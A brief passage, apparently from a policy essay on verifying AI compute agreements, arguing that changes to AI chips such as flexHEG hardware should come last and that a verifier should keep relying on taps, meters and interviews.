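Changes to the AI chips should come last. The prover has already bought its chips, a second brand might use the same foundry, and new hardware such as flexHEG would take years to reach most data centres. If it does arrive, the verifier should use it alongside the taps, meters and interviews that do not depend on it.
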